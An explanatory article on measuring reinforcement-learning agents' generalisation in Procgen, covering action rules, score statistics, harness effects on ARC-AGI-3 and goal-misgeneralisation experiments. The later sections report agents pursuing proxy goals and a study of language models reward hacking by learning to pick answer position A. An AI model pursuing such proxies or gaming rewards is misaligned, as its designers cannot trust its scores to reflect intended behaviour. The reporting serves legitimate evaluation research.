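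When an agent has no memory and is uncertain about a new level, the best policy can include some randomness. But the amount has to match the agent's uncertainty, and Ghosh and colleagues also prove that adding randomness indiscriminately can fail badly. An agent that samples its actions can still score below chance. When they trained a PPO agent on only 50 Maze levels, its score on new mazes fell during training and ended below that of the random policy it started from.

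Greedy play could also fail because Procgen has duplicate actions. In Miner, three different actions move the character left. If each has a probability of 15% and another action has 20%, a greedy agent picks the 20% action, even though the policy gives moving left a total probability of 45%.

Keshari tested a rule that adds up the probabilities of equivalent actions and then chooses the most probable group. The rule chose a different group from plain greedy play on 38% of steps in Miner, 61% in CoinRun and 73% in Heist. Scores fell from 0.60 to 0.47 in Miner, from 3.57 to 2.71 in CoinRun, and from 0.45 to 0.08 in Heist. The rule did not do significantly better than plain greedy play in any of the eight games.

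This result counts against split probabilities as the main cause and is consistent with repeated mistakes, though Keshari does not claim to have isolated the mechanism. Some actions are equivalent only in certain situations, and the test did not group those. The grouping may also have merged actions that differ, since the average score in StarPilot fell by 3.2 points even though the action rule should hardly matter there. A direct test would count how often greedy agents get stuck in a loop and check whether an occasional random action frees them.

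### What published test code does

Keshari read the released code of twelve Procgen projects from 2019 to 2025 to find out which action rule other researchers use. Eleven test agents on held-out levels, and the twelfth trains on the full range of levels and has no separate test.

All eleven projects sample the actions of their PPO-type agents during testing, which makes their scores more comparable than they might have been. Only two chose sampling deliberately, one with an explicit instruction in the test code and the other with a documented option. The other nine make no explicit choice in their test code. Three of them leave a function at its default setting, which is to sample, and six reuse the sampling step from training.

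The six projects that reuse the training code, including Procgen's own baseline, also calculate the test score during training, as a running average over recent test episodes. The network changes between these episodes, so the average combines results from several versions of the policy. If the agent is still improving, the average tends to lag behind the final policy. The agents do not learn from the test episodes, and the training scores are the same kind of running average, so the two scores can still be compared to measure the generalisation gap. Keshari did not measure how far these averages differ from a test of the finished agent.

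The audit gives no reason to think that any published score is wrong, and Keshari does not suggest it. The projects may have used other test programs that they never released. Even so, a published rate of solved levels probably describes the agent when its actions are sampled. Someone who runs the same network greedily, perhaps because predictable behaviour seems safer, would be using a policy that the test did not cover.

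### Normalised scores, small gaps and impossible levels

Procgen's normalised return uses a stricter reference than random play. For its lower constant, *R*<sub>min</sub>, Cobbe and colleagues trained a policy with the image masked out. Such a policy can still learn which actions tend to pay off. In CoinRun this presumably means heading right and jumping a lot, and it earns 5 points, compared with 3.28 for random play. Keshari's sampled CoinRun agents averaged 5.72 points, which gives a normalised return of

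(5.72 − 5) / (10 − 5) = 0.14

On this scale random play scores −0.34, so the same agents are well above random play but only slightly better than the masked policy, which cannot see the game. In Dodgeball, the sampled agents scored 1.09, more than twice the 0.47 from random play but less than the masked policy's 1.5.

The upper constant, *R*<sub>max</sub>, is set in one of three ways, depending on the game. In CoinRun, Maze, Heist and eight others, it is the highest possible reward. In three games, it is the highest achievable reward averaged over many generated levels. For StarPilot and FruitBot, Procgen's designers used the score of a PPO agent after 8 billion training steps, which they judged to be very close to optimal. A normalised return of 1 is therefore a perfect score in CoinRun, but in StarPilot it only equals the PPO agent's score.

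Some of the small generalisation gaps in Keshari's study come from agents that play badly on both training levels and new ones. The sampled CoinRun agents averaged 5.74 points on training levels and 5.72 on new ones, so the gap was practically zero, but they failed on more than 40% of the levels in each set. In Heist, switching from sampled to greedy play cut the gap from 1.54 points to 0.71, but it also made the agents worse than random play on both sets, with 1.16 points on training levels and 0.45 on new ones.

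At the top of the scale, the difficulty is that some levels may be impossible. If a share *u* of the levels cannot be solved, an agent that solves a share *q* of the others has a solved-level rate of

*q* · (1 − *u*)

The Procgen designers estimate that *u* is below 1% in each game, but it could be close to 1%. If 1% of levels were impossible, an agent that solves 60% of all levels would be solving 60.6% of the solvable ones, which is hardly different. The effect would be much larger for an agent that solves 98%, because half of its failures would be on impossible levels and its failure rate on solvable levels would be about 1% instead of 2%.

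### Chance in the draw of levels and in training

Keshari also examined how much the random choice of test levels could affect a conclusion. Unless the researcher sets a seed, Procgen picks different held-out levels each time the test runs. Keshari compared the two networks on new Heist levels after longer training, using each of the three draws separately. The p-value, the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the networks were equally good, ranged from 0.028 to 0.27. Results below 0.05 conventionally count as significant, so the draw of levels alone could determine whether a paper reported a significant difference between the networks. Testing on more levels reduces this uncertainty.

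The networks' generalisation gaps differed significantly on every draw. IMPALA-CNN's gap was larger by about 1.1 points on average, and roughly a third of that difference came from its higher score on training levels. But both networks scored close to the score from random play on new levels, so the comparison is weak evidence about which generalises better.

Testing on more levels cannot remove the uncertainty that comes from training, because two runs of the same algorithm start from different random weights, collect different experience and produce different agents. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) studied how much this variation matters when researchers train only a few agents per method, typically three to ten for each game.

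"Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice" tested five methods on a benchmark of 26 Atari games, training each method 100 times on every game. To simulate small experiments, it repeatedly picked a few of these runs at random and calculated the median score across games. The medians varied so much that a small experiment could easily rank two methods in the wrong order. The paper estimates that a reliable median would take 50 to 100 runs, which is more than most research projects can do.

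How researchers calculated the score could also affect results more than which method they used. Some projects reported the highest score reached during training instead of the score at the end. When Agarwal and colleagues scored an older method the same way as a newer one that researchers had claimed was better, the older method scored far higher.

For small experiments, "Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice" recommends replacing the median with the interquartile mean, which drops the lowest and highest quarters of all scores and averages the rest. This mean varies less than the median from one set of runs to the next, and a few extreme scores have little influence on it. The paper also recommends reporting a range instead of a single number. To calculate the range, researchers randomly pick runs for each game, allowing repeats, compute the overall score,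 and repeat this thousands of times. The middle 95% of the results form the range.

Agarwal and colleagues also re-examined six methods on Procgen, with ten runs per game for each. For pairs in which one method had claimed to improve on the other, they estimated

*P*(*X* > *Y*) = (1/*M*) · Σ<sub>*m*</sub> *P*(*X*<sub>*m*</sub> > *Y*<sub>*m*</sub>)

One way to compare two methods is to estimate the chance that a run of one beats a run of the other on a randomly chosen Procgen game. At 50%, neither method is more likely to win. UCB-DrAC, a method based on data augmentation, had only a 40 to 50% chance of beating an earlier method called PLR. For several other claimed improvements, the chance was 50 to 70%. The measure ignores the size of an improvement, so a method with a 60% chance of winning could still be much better on the games where it wins. These results do suggest that small differences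 between published Procgen scores, based on a handful of runs, are weak evidence that one agent is better than another.

### How far Keshari's results reach

Keshari's study is a September 2026 preprint by a single independent researcher, and it covers one training algorithm on half of Procgen's games. Keshari wrote the statistical plan after a first analysis of the same agents, so the plan protects less against chance findings than one written in advance would.

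The agents were also weak, with a mean normalised score of 0.19 on new levels, lower than standard training reaches. Besides the short training, Keshari names two likely causes. The agents trained on only 16 copies of the game at a time, and the training program did not rescale or cap rewards as Procgen's own does. The action rule matters most when a policy does not clearly favour one action, and weak training tends to produce such policies. The rule's effect could be much smaller for an agent that solves 95% of new levels.

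Keshari trained agents in three of the games for 25 million steps, the length of Procgen's standard easy protocol. These runs also used 256 copies of the game instead of 16, so the results reflect both changes.

The main findings held in Heist. The sampled agents now solved about 69% of their training levels, up from 44%, but still only 30% of new ones, compared with 32% for random play. Greedy agents solved about 9% of new levels, again well below random play. The gap between training and new levels more than doubled because the agents improved only on the levels they practised.

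In StarPilot and FruitBot, agents stayed far above the floor under both rules. Their gaps also grew, from around zero to 2.1 points in StarPilot and from 1.2 to 5.9 in FruitBot. Keshari did not extend training in Miner or CoinRun, so it is unknown whether the contrast between sampled and greedy play in those games would persist with longer training.

### The same problem in ARC-AGI-3

Recent tests of general-purpose AI models on games have run into a similar problem. ARC-AGI-3 is a collection of turn-based puzzle games whose rules and goals the player has to discover. People designed the games by hand, which made it practical to check before release that they were neither too easy to solve by chance nor too hard for people. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation required that a random player solve a level no more than once in 10,000 attempts, with some leniency for the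 easy opening levels. It also kept only games that at least two of ten human testers had completed in full.

Apart from a cap for unusually fast solutions, the score for a completed level is (*h*/*a*)<sup>2</sup>, where *h* is the number of actions a typical successful human tester took and *a* is the number the model took. The score therefore differs from the share of levels solved. A model that completes every level but always takes twice as many actions as the human would score 25%.

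To play a game, a language model needs a program, called a harness, that sends it the state of the game and passes its chosen action back. Like the action rule in Procgen, the harness affects the score even when the trained network stays the same. In one game, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% without a special harness and 97.1% with one that researchers had built while studying a few of the public games. In another game, it scored 0% with or without that harness.

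According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% at maximum reasoning effort with the Standard harness, under which a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. At the same effort, it scored 98.6% with the Provider Adapter, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning between turns and condenses long conversations. Its best score with the Provider Adapter was 99.9%, at a different reasoning setting.

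OpenAI had reported a similar effect for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the company attributes the improvement to retaining the model's reasoning and condensing its history. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that a widely repeated comparison, which TNW had also printed, set Astra's 99.9% against GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. The 7.8% came from the Standard harness, on which Astra scored 62.7%.

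## What follows mathematically from an average over levels

Even a perfectly measured solved-level rate is only an average, and agents with very different patterns of failure can have the same one. Let *s*(*x*) be the per-level solve probability, the chance that the agent solves level *x* on a single attempt, and let *P*(*x*) be the probability that the generator produces that level. The solved-level rate is then

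*S* = Σ<sub>*x*</sub> *P*(*x*) · *s*(*x*)

Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, give an example with two tasks. The agent meets the first task 75% of the time and succeeds on 20% of its attempts at it. It meets the second task 25% of the time and succeeds on 80%. Its overall success rate is 0.75 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.8 = 35%, which is not its success rate on either task. If the two tasks swapped frequencies, the same agent would score 65%.

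### Two agents that both score 98.29%

The best test rate in the original CoinRun experiments was 98.29%, an average over five trained agents that each played 10,000 test episodes. A single agent with this rate would fail in about 171 of its 10,000 episodes. The standard error of the estimate is

√(0.9829 × 0.0171 / 10,000) ≈ 0.0013

or 0.13 percentage points, so there is little doubt about the average. The distribution of the failures over levels is another matter. Consider two imaginary agents:

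- Agent A always fails on 1.71% of levels and always succeeds on the rest.
- Agent B has a 1.71% chance of failing on every level, whichever level it is.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Solved-level rate, one attempt per level | 98.29% | 98.29% |
| Levels solved on all ten of ten attempts | 98.29% | 84.2% |
| Levels solved at least once in ten attempts | 98.29% | Almost 100% |
| Success rate on the levels that A cannot solve | 0% | 98.29% |

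The 84.2% is 0.9829<sup>10</sup>, which assumes that agent B's attempts are independent of each other.

With one attempt per level, both agents have a 1.71% chance of failing each new level. A may fail because the generator produces one of A's bad levels, and B because the attempt goes wrong. Any sequence of successes and failures is as probable for A as for B, so no statistical analysis can distinguish them, however long the sequence is. The CoinRun test was in effect a test of this kind, because with 2<sup>32</sup> seeds, the chance that any level came up twice in 10,000 episodes is about 1%.

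The tester could learn more by looking at the failed levels. If nearly all of them had a wide chasm, for example, that would be evidence that the agent is not B, whose failures do not depend on the level.

A real agent can fall anywhere between these extremes, depending partly on its action rule. In a deterministic game, a greedy agent plays a given level the same way each time, so it either always or never solves that level, like agent A. A sampling agent's attempts can differ, so some levels will have a solve probability between 0 and 1.

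If a failed attempt does little harm, agent B can try again, whereas agent A will keep failing on the same level. However, a user who knows which levels agent A fails can avoid them. This doesn't work for agent B, because its failures aren't confined to particular levels.

### Repeating the attempts

The quickest way to distinguish the agents is to replay the failed levels. If each agent failed 171 of 10,000 episodes and then tried each failed level once more, agent A would solve none of them and agent B would solve about 168. The new attempts must use fresh random numbers, because otherwise agent B might repeat the same actions and fail again.

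For an agent between the two extremes, the success rate on these retries shows how much of the variation comes from chance within levels. Milletarì and Kundu separate the two sources of variation for a test with *M* independently drawn tasks and *N* attempts at each:

Var(average score) = ( τ<sup>2</sup> + *w*/*N* ) / *M*

Here τ<sup>2</sup> is the variance of the solve probability from one level to another, and *w* is the average of *s*(*x*) · (1 − *s*(*x*)), the variance of a single attempt at a given level. Agent A has *w* = 0 and agent B has τ<sup>2</sup> = 0, but for both, τ<sup>2</sup> + *w* equals *S* · (1 − *S*), which is about 0.0168. The sum is the same for every agent with the same solved-level rate, so when *N* is 1, the variance of the score doesn't show how much comes from τ<sup>2</sup> and how much from *w* either.

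If the number of episodes is fixed, repeating attempts reduces the number of levels that can be tested. Suppose a researcher uses the 10,000 episodes to play 1,000 levels ten times each. The standard error is still 0.13 points for agent B but rises to 0.41 points for agent A, because ten attempts at the same level give no more information about A than one. A sensible compromise is to play many levels once and then repeat only a sample of them, including the failures.

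Tests of tool-using language-model agents often include repeated attempts and report two measures. The first, pass@*k*, is the chance of solving a task at least once in *k* tries. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, proposed the second, pass^*k*, which is the chance of solving it every time. To estimate it, they run each task several times, calculate the share of all possible groups of *k* runs that contain only successes, and average over tasks. On their simulated retail customer-service tasks, GPT-4o succeeded about 61% of the time on one try but only about 25% of the time on all eight. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, gave more recent models 20 attempts at each of 507 business tasks, such as changing a booking or updating an insurance claim. Kimi-K3 averaged 57.37% on a single attempt, solved 93.89% of the tasks at least once and solved 17.60%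 every time. It therefore had mixed results on about 76% of tasks. Neither a fixed set of impossible tasks nor a uniform failure rate would produce that pattern. Claude Opus 5 was only 9 points ahead on a single attempt (66.50%) but 30 points ahead on solving a task all 20 times (47.53%). Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, ran 15 models five times per task on 26 airline tasks from τ-bench and on GAIA, a set of tasks for general-purpose assistants. Models often succeeded at a task on one run and failed on another, even though the researchers had turned off random sampling wherever the model allowed it. An agent that fails a task every time gets full marks on their consistency measure, so a high score does not imply success.

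### What a perfect score allows

An agent that solves every test level may still fail on others. If its true failure rate is *f*, the chance that it solves *n* independently drawn levels without a failure is (1 − *f*)<sup>*n*</sup>. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect score, set this chance to 5%:

(1 − *f*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05, so *f* = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/*n*</sup> ≈ 3/*n*

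The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* derives the exact formula for small medical studies in which no patient has a particular side effect. For 100 levels, the exact limit is 2.95% and the approximation is 3%.

A perfect score on 100 levels is therefore weaker evidence than it looks. An agent that fails on 1.71% of levels, like A and B, has an 18% chance of solving all 100. If a researcher tests 20 such agents whose failures are independent, there is a 98% chance that at least one gets a perfect score. The 3/*n* bound does not apply to an agent picked for its score on the same test levels, so that agent needs to be tested on new levels.

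The required number of levels grows quickly as the tolerated failure rate falls. An agent must solve about 3,000 levels without a failure to support the claim that it fails on fewer than one in 1,000, and about 3 million for one in a million. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies the same calculation to sets of prompts that test whether a language model gives harmful answers. If a model gives no harmful answers to 520 prompts, the upper bound on its rate of harmful answers is 0.57%. A model that gives a harmful answer to one prompt in 1,000 would have a 73.1% chance of giving none in a test of 313 prompts.

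In a game, *n* is the number of levels, not episodes. For example, Keshari's 384 test episodes per agent came from a pool of 100 held-out levels. If an agent like A had succeeded in every episode, repeating levels would have added no information, and the bound for new levels from the generator would be about 3% at best. Using 3/384 would give 0.8%, which is too optimistic.

The bound also applies only to the average over the generator's levels. After 10,000 levels without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.03%, and a rate that high could mean that the agent always fails on about 1.3 million of CoinRun's 4.3 billion seeds.

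### When the mix of levels changes

The solved-level rate does put a limit on failures under one type of shift, in which the same levels occur but some become more common. Let *Q*(*x*) be the new probability of level *x*, and suppose that no level becomes more than *c* times as likely as before, so that *Q*(*x*) ≤ *c* · *P*(*x*) for every level. The agent and the rules of the game stay the same, so each level keeps its solve probability. The new failure rate is

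Σ<sub>*x*</sub> *Q*(*x*) · (1 − *s*(*x*)) ≤ *c* · Σ<sub>*x*</sub> *P*(*x*) · (1 − *s*(*x*))

The sum on the right is the old failure rate. The new failure rate is therefore at most *c* times the old one.

For example, CoinRun's generator picks difficulty 1, 2 or 3 with equal probability. A test that uses only difficulty 3 makes each of those levels three times as likely, so *c* is 3. An agent that fails on 1.71% of levels from the full generator can therefore fail on at most 3 × 1.71% = 5.13% of difficulty-3 levels. The 1.71% is an estimate, and allowing for sampling error, the true rate could be about 1.9%, which would raise the limit to roughly 5.8%.

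Agents A and B scored the same in the standard test but can now score differently. Agent B still fails 1.71% of the time, because its failure rate is the same on every level. Agent A's failure rate reaches the full 5.13% if all its bad levels have difficulty 3, and is zero if none of them do. A tester who recorded each level's difficulty can measure the failure rate at difficulty 3 directly, since about a third of the original 10,000 episodes were at that setting. The bound is more useful for shifts that nobody has measured, provided that someone can estimate *c*.

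As *c* grows, the bound soon stops being informative. It reaches 100% at *c* = 58.5, and agent A would in fact fail every time if the new test consisted entirely of its bad levels, each of which would then be 58.5 times as likely as before. In general, a shift of size *c* does the most harm when it concentrates the test on the 1/*c* of levels where the agent does worst, so the worst-share success rate can be more informative than the average.

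A level that the training generator never produces has *P*(*x*) = 0, so no finite *c* satisfies the condition. This happens when a tester moves CoinRun's coin somewhere it never was in training. Levels with the coin there add nothing to the sum behind the 98.29%, so the agent could solve all or none of them without changing that score. The same applies to a texture or a strength of gravity that never occurred in training.

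If only some levels in the new test are of this kind, a partial bound remains. Let *u* be their share, and suppose the rest occur in their usual proportions. The failure rate is at most

*u* + (1 − *u*) · 1.71%

If the coin is moved in 10% of levels, the limit is 11.5%, and nearly all of that comes from levels the original test gives no information about. To get a tighter limit, the tester needs either results from levels with a moved coin or an argument about how the agent works, for example that its network responds to the coin itself and not to the coin's usual place.

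### Why the best policy in training may not be the best on new levels

The bounds above concern what a test score implies about other levels. Ghosh and colleagues consider training scores instead, and conclude that the policy with the best training score can be the wrong one for new levels, even if they come from the same generator.

They illustrate this with a robot that has to find the otters in a zoo. It can look through the windows of the enclosures, which succeeds 95% of the time in any zoo, or it can read a hand-drawn map at the entrance. The robot can learn to read every map in the training zoos perfectly, so training favours the map. But if it reads fewer than 95% of new maps correctly, looking through the windows would have been better. Nothing is hidden from the robot in the usual sense, because the map shows exactly where the otters are, but it has too few training maps to learn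 how to read new ones.

Ghosh and colleagues describe this situation as a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, a decision problem in which the agent does not see the full state. Their construction has three steps:

1. Start with a probability distribution over all the games that the agent might be playing. Each of these is a complete game, with its own rule for what happens on every level.
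2. Update the distribution using what happened on the training levels. Several games usually remain possible, because they agree on those levels and differ on others.
3. At the start of each episode, draw one of the remaining games at random and let the agent play it without telling it which one it is.

They call the resulting problem the epistemic POMDP because the hidden part of the state reflects what the agent doesn't know. If the initial distribution is right, a policy's average return in this problem equals its expected return at test time. The best policy for new levels is therefore the best policy for a problem with hidden information. Such a policy generally uses memory or, if the agent has none, randomness, as in the guessing game with pictures of clothing.

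A simple maze shows how large the effect on the solved-level rate can be. Suppose each level has one fork, a wrong turn leads back to it, and the agent has time for ten tries. The agent can identify the right path from the picture on all training levels but on only 70% of new ones. An agent that has no memory and always follows its best guess solves 100% of training levels and 70% of new ones. An agent that tosses a coin at the fork fails only if all ten tosses are wrong, so it solves 99.9% of both. Training for the highest score would select the first agent, which scores 0.1 points higher on training levels but about 30 points lower on new ones. The first agent also resembles agent A, since it fails every time on 30% of new levels.

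Ghosh and colleagues tested the idea with the clothing pictures from their guessing game. They trained a deep Q-learning agent on 10,000 pictures and allowed up to 20 guesses per picture. On new pictures, the agent either named the category correctly on its first guess or repeated the same wrong answer until it ran out of guesses. A variant that guessed at random after a wrong first answer did better, as did one that worked through the categories from most to least likely. All three had performed equally well in training.

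They also prove that a policy can be optimal in almost every possible game and still do worse than random play. In the proof, the agent chooses at each step between staying, which earns nothing, and switching, which earns 1 point in the likely game and loses many points in an unlikely one. If the unlikely game has a probability of 1% and switching loses 199 points there, always switching is optimal with 99% probability, but its average return is 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 199 = −1 point per step. An agent that picks between the two actions at random averages −0.5 points per step.

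This result depends on the size of the rare loss, and CoinRun has no large losses because a failed level earns nothing. If a policy is as good as any other on 99% of levels, the share of levels it solves can be at most 1 percentage point below the best possible. In such a game, randomness can raise that share substantially only if the deterministic policy fails on many new levels, as in the maze with the fork.

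The argument does not favour randomness everywhere. A maze agent may do best to act deterministically in mazes like those it knows and explore at random in unfamiliar ones.

Ghosh and colleagues developed a method called LEEP to approximate the right amount of randomness for each situation. LEEP trains four PPO policies on different, overlapping samples of the training levels and penalises each for departing from a combined policy. For every action, the combined policy takes the highest probability that any of the four gives it, then rescales these values to add up to 1. When the four disagree, several actions keep a substantial probability.

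With 200 training levels, LEEP scored higher than PPO on new levels in Maze, Heist and Dodgeball and about the same in BigFish. An ensemble trained without the penalty also beat PPO in Maze, though by less, so combining several policies accounts for part of the gain. The researchers chose these four games because earlier work had found large generalisation gaps in them. They call their use of a few samples to represent the agent's uncertainty a crude approximation.

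## Experiments that move the goal

An agent that scores highly on CoinRun's standard levels could still fail at any rate, even every time, when the coin is somewhere the generator never puts it. Researchers have therefore built such levels and tested trained agents on them. Many agents run past the coin to the end of the level, still jumping and dodging competently.

### Agents that run past the coin

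In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained PPO agents on 100,000 CoinRun levels for 200 million steps. The coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. Cobbe and colleagues' agents had needed only about 16,000 levels to play new levels almost as well as the ones they had trained on, so memorisation is unlikely to explain how the agents later behaved.

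The researchers then put the coin at a random reachable place and tested the agents without further training. The agents generally ignored the coin and continued to the end of the level. Agents from separate training runs behaved the same way.

The agents could have been trying to run to the right or to reach the tall end wall, which had always been next to the coin. To find out which, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. In all 114 cases in which the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept moving right.

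PPO also trains a second output, called the critic, which estimates how much reward is still to come. The researchers compared the critic's estimates on 950 images from different stages of a level, with and without a visible coin. The estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference. In the test with the permeable wall, the estimate peaked just before the wall, but the policy kept going. The two outputs had learned different substitutes for the coin, so the critic's estimates don't reliably predict where the policy will go.

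### Lost skill and wrong goals

Langosco and colleagues separate goal misgeneralisation from a loss of skill with a formal definition, which compares two explanations of the agent's path through a level, τ:

*p*<sub>agent</sub>(τ) = Σ<sub>*R*</sub> η(*R*) · *p*(τ | *R*)

*p*<sub>device</sub>(τ) = Σ<sub>*d*</sub> η(*d*) · *p*(τ | *d*)

Under the first explanation, the path serves some goal *R*. We compute the path's probability for a player with each goal on a list, then average these probabilities using the weights η(*R*). Under the second, the path comes from a "device", a fixed rule *d* that links observations to actions without any goal, and we average over possible rules in the same way. A policy misgeneralises its goal if it earns little reward in the changed environment and its paths are, on average, more probable under the goal-directed explanation than under the device explanation.

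The researchers checked the definition on artificial paths in a 20-by-20 grid. They calculated a 99.99% probability that a path leading straight to the goal's former location was goal-directed. The probability was 6.7% for a path that wandered at random, as a policy might if it had memorised one route and started somewhere else. In larger games the calculation quickly becomes intractable and a sensible list of goals is hard to draw up, so for CoinRun the researchers relied on watching what the agents did.

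In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues use a different definition, which also requires that the agent be capable of achieving the intended goal in the new setting. They provisionally count an agent as capable if a little extra training would make it succeed. Without this requirement, an agent that could never have reached the moved coin might count as having the wrong goal.

Their examples show why the distinction matters in games where agents can lose points for mistakes. In one, an agent has to visit coloured spheres in the right order and loses points for each wrong visit. During training, a partner that knew the order often accompanied it. When Shah and colleagues replaced the partner with one that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent kept following and scored far worse than random play. When they instead turned the agent's view upside down, it only got stuck.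 CoinRun scores do not reflect this difference in harm, because an agent that dies and an agent that runs skilfully past the coin both score zero.

### Why ordinary test levels do not reveal the substitute goal

A substitute goal that matches the intended one in training is known as a proxy. On CoinRun's default levels, reaching the right-hand end is a proxy for collecting the coin. Two equally skilled agents, one with each goal, have the same solve probability on every level that the generator can produce:

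*s*<sub>coin</sub>(*x*) = *s*<sub>end</sub>(*x*) whenever *P*(*x*) > 0

Their solved-level rates and generalisation gaps are therefore equal too, however many new levels the test includes.

The reward during training has the same limitation. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) includes a general lemma that if the training environment is ambiguous between the intended goal and a substantially different one, training may produce an agent that pursues the different one in other environments. The lemma shows only that this can happen. Which goal an agent learns depends on what the network and the training algorithm pick up most easily. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn proxies that rely on simpler features than the intended goal or that give more frequent feedback. Moving right relies on simpler features than finding a coin and gives more frequent feedback.

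*Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) applies the same design to language models, training them on multiple-choice questions whose correct answer is always in position A. Every training example is factually correct, but the models learn to pick whichever answer is in position A. Further training on questions without this pattern reverses the change, though unevenly.

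### How much the coin has to move in training

Langosco and colleagues also trained agents with different shares of levels in which the coin was placed randomly. With a share of 2%, the agents missed the moved coin far less often, and larger shares helped more. In a set of 100,000 levels, 2% is 2,000 levels on which an agent could miss the reward by running to the end.

Shah and colleagues replicated the experiment with a different training algorithm and a network that had a memory. They used about 100 million training levels, averaged over ten training runs, and tested each setting on 1,000 episodes. Agents that trained with the coin at the far right again ran past it when it was elsewhere. But spreading the coins evenly over the rightmost 20% of the level during training was enough for agents to collect coins in the rest of it too.

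Langosco and colleagues trained agents in a maze game to find a piece of cheese that was always in the upper right corner. When they moved the cheese, the agents still went to the corner. They then let the cheese appear anywhere within a region around the corner and enlarged the region step by step. Performance with the cheese in random places improved, but the agents kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large, even though the cheese was no longer always in the corner during training.

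All these remedies depend on someone knowing which feature to vary. Shah and colleagues consider this the main weakness of more diverse training, because any training environment keeps many things fixed that its designer will not think of. The problem appeared in one of their grid games without anyone changing the game. The agent collects apples while monsters chase it, and shields protect it from them. Agents trained on episodes of 25 steps nearly always had monsters around. In episodes of 200 steps, they often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting useless shields at the expense of apples. Agents trained on episodes of 100 steps had experienced levels without monsters and behaved almost exactly like agents trained on 200.

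Shah and colleagues caution that researchers designed many of these examples to produce goal misgeneralisation. The examples prove that it happens, but they give little indication of how often it would happen in a game that wasn't modified to cause it.

### Colours, shapes and keys

Two visible features can also coincide in training. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line placed at random in a maze, then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It went for the gem 89% of the time, excluding cases in which it had to cross the red line to get there. With 102 trials, the standard error is about 3 percentage points, so the preference is clear. The training reward did not distinguish between seeking lines and seeking yellow things, so whether the preference is a mistake depends on which the designer wanted.

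Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, examined this result with more than 1,000 agents and found that it is weaker evidence about colour and shape than it seems. In the original game, shrinking the image to the size the agent receives made lines invisible about half the time and gems only about a fifth of the time. They therefore redrew the objects and used small mazes without dead ends.

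They then trained 100 agents to reach a yellow line, changing only the random seed that sets the network's starting weights and the training levels. Most agents again strongly preferred a yellow gem to a red line. But when the line was green, many preferred it, while others still went for the gem.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek trace the split to how images are stored. A screen makes yellow by combining red and green, and the network receives each as a separate channel. An agent can therefore learn to find a yellow line through either channel, and which one it uses is largely a matter of chance. An agent that uses the green channel will later favour green objects, which can look like a preference for lines. In a simpler version with black backgrounds, the channel accounted for only about 56% of the variation between agents.

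Of 512 agents trained to reach a white line, only one both navigated well and strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. Testing one agent therefore may not predict how another agent trained the same way will behave, even if both solve every ordinary level.

A later experiment showed more structure in agents' preferences than this might suggest. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to reach objects of particular shapes and colours in generated mazes. Twelve agents trained on one goal, and the other 96 trained on one goal and then another. Each agent then played 100 episodes with each of the 276 possible pairs of 24 objects, some of which had shapes or colours that never appeared in training.

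Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent and assumed that the chance of choosing object A over object B depends only on the difference:

*P*(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(score(A) − score(B))</sup>)

Scores fitted to three quarters of the data correctly predicted the agent's more frequent choice in 89.73% of the remaining pairs. Shape generally mattered more than colour, the reverse of the yellow-gem result. The agent also kept preferences from the first stage of training through the second, even for features that the second goal did not have.

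The researchers then predicted an agent's choices from its training history alone. They used a simple model in which a few numbers represent how much the agent values each feature, and these numbers change during simulated training. The predictions were accurate, even for kinds of training history that the model had not been fitted to. This approach first requires test results from many similar agents, and so far it has been tried only in small mazes.

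In the last of the 2021 experiments, Keys and Chests, which Langosco and colleagues adapted from Procgen's Heist, the agent has to collect keys to reach its goal of opening chests. It earns a reward for each chest it opens, and each chest uses up one key. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was sensible. Test levels had twice as many keys as chests. The agents went out of their way to collect all the keys before opening the last chests, although half the keys were useless. Sometimes an agent spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which only showed how many it was carrying.

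### The coin-blind baseline

An agent that runs to the end of a level will sometimes hit a moved coin by accident, so the share of levels it solves can look respectable. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues trained a standard agent with the coin at the right-hand end and tested it on 50,000 levels with the coin in random places (*CoinRun*, Aligned AI, 2023). It got the coin in 59.13% of them.

For comparison, they tested a simple program that chose at random among moving right, jumping right, and moving down and right. It did not use the screen and got the coin in 55.50% of levels. With 50,000 levels each for the agent and the program, the standard error of the difference is about 0.3 percentage points, so the trained agent's lead of 3.63 points is real. Armstrong and colleagues think it is plausible that the lead comes entirely from avoiding monsters and lava and from not getting stuck. In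 one example, the agent jumps up and down against the right wall while the coin is in view behind it.

Making the coin invisible is a more precise check, because the agent keeps its skills and just can't see the coin. When Shah and colleagues did this, their original agent earned almost exactly the same reward as with a visible coin, which suggests that it collected coins only by accident.

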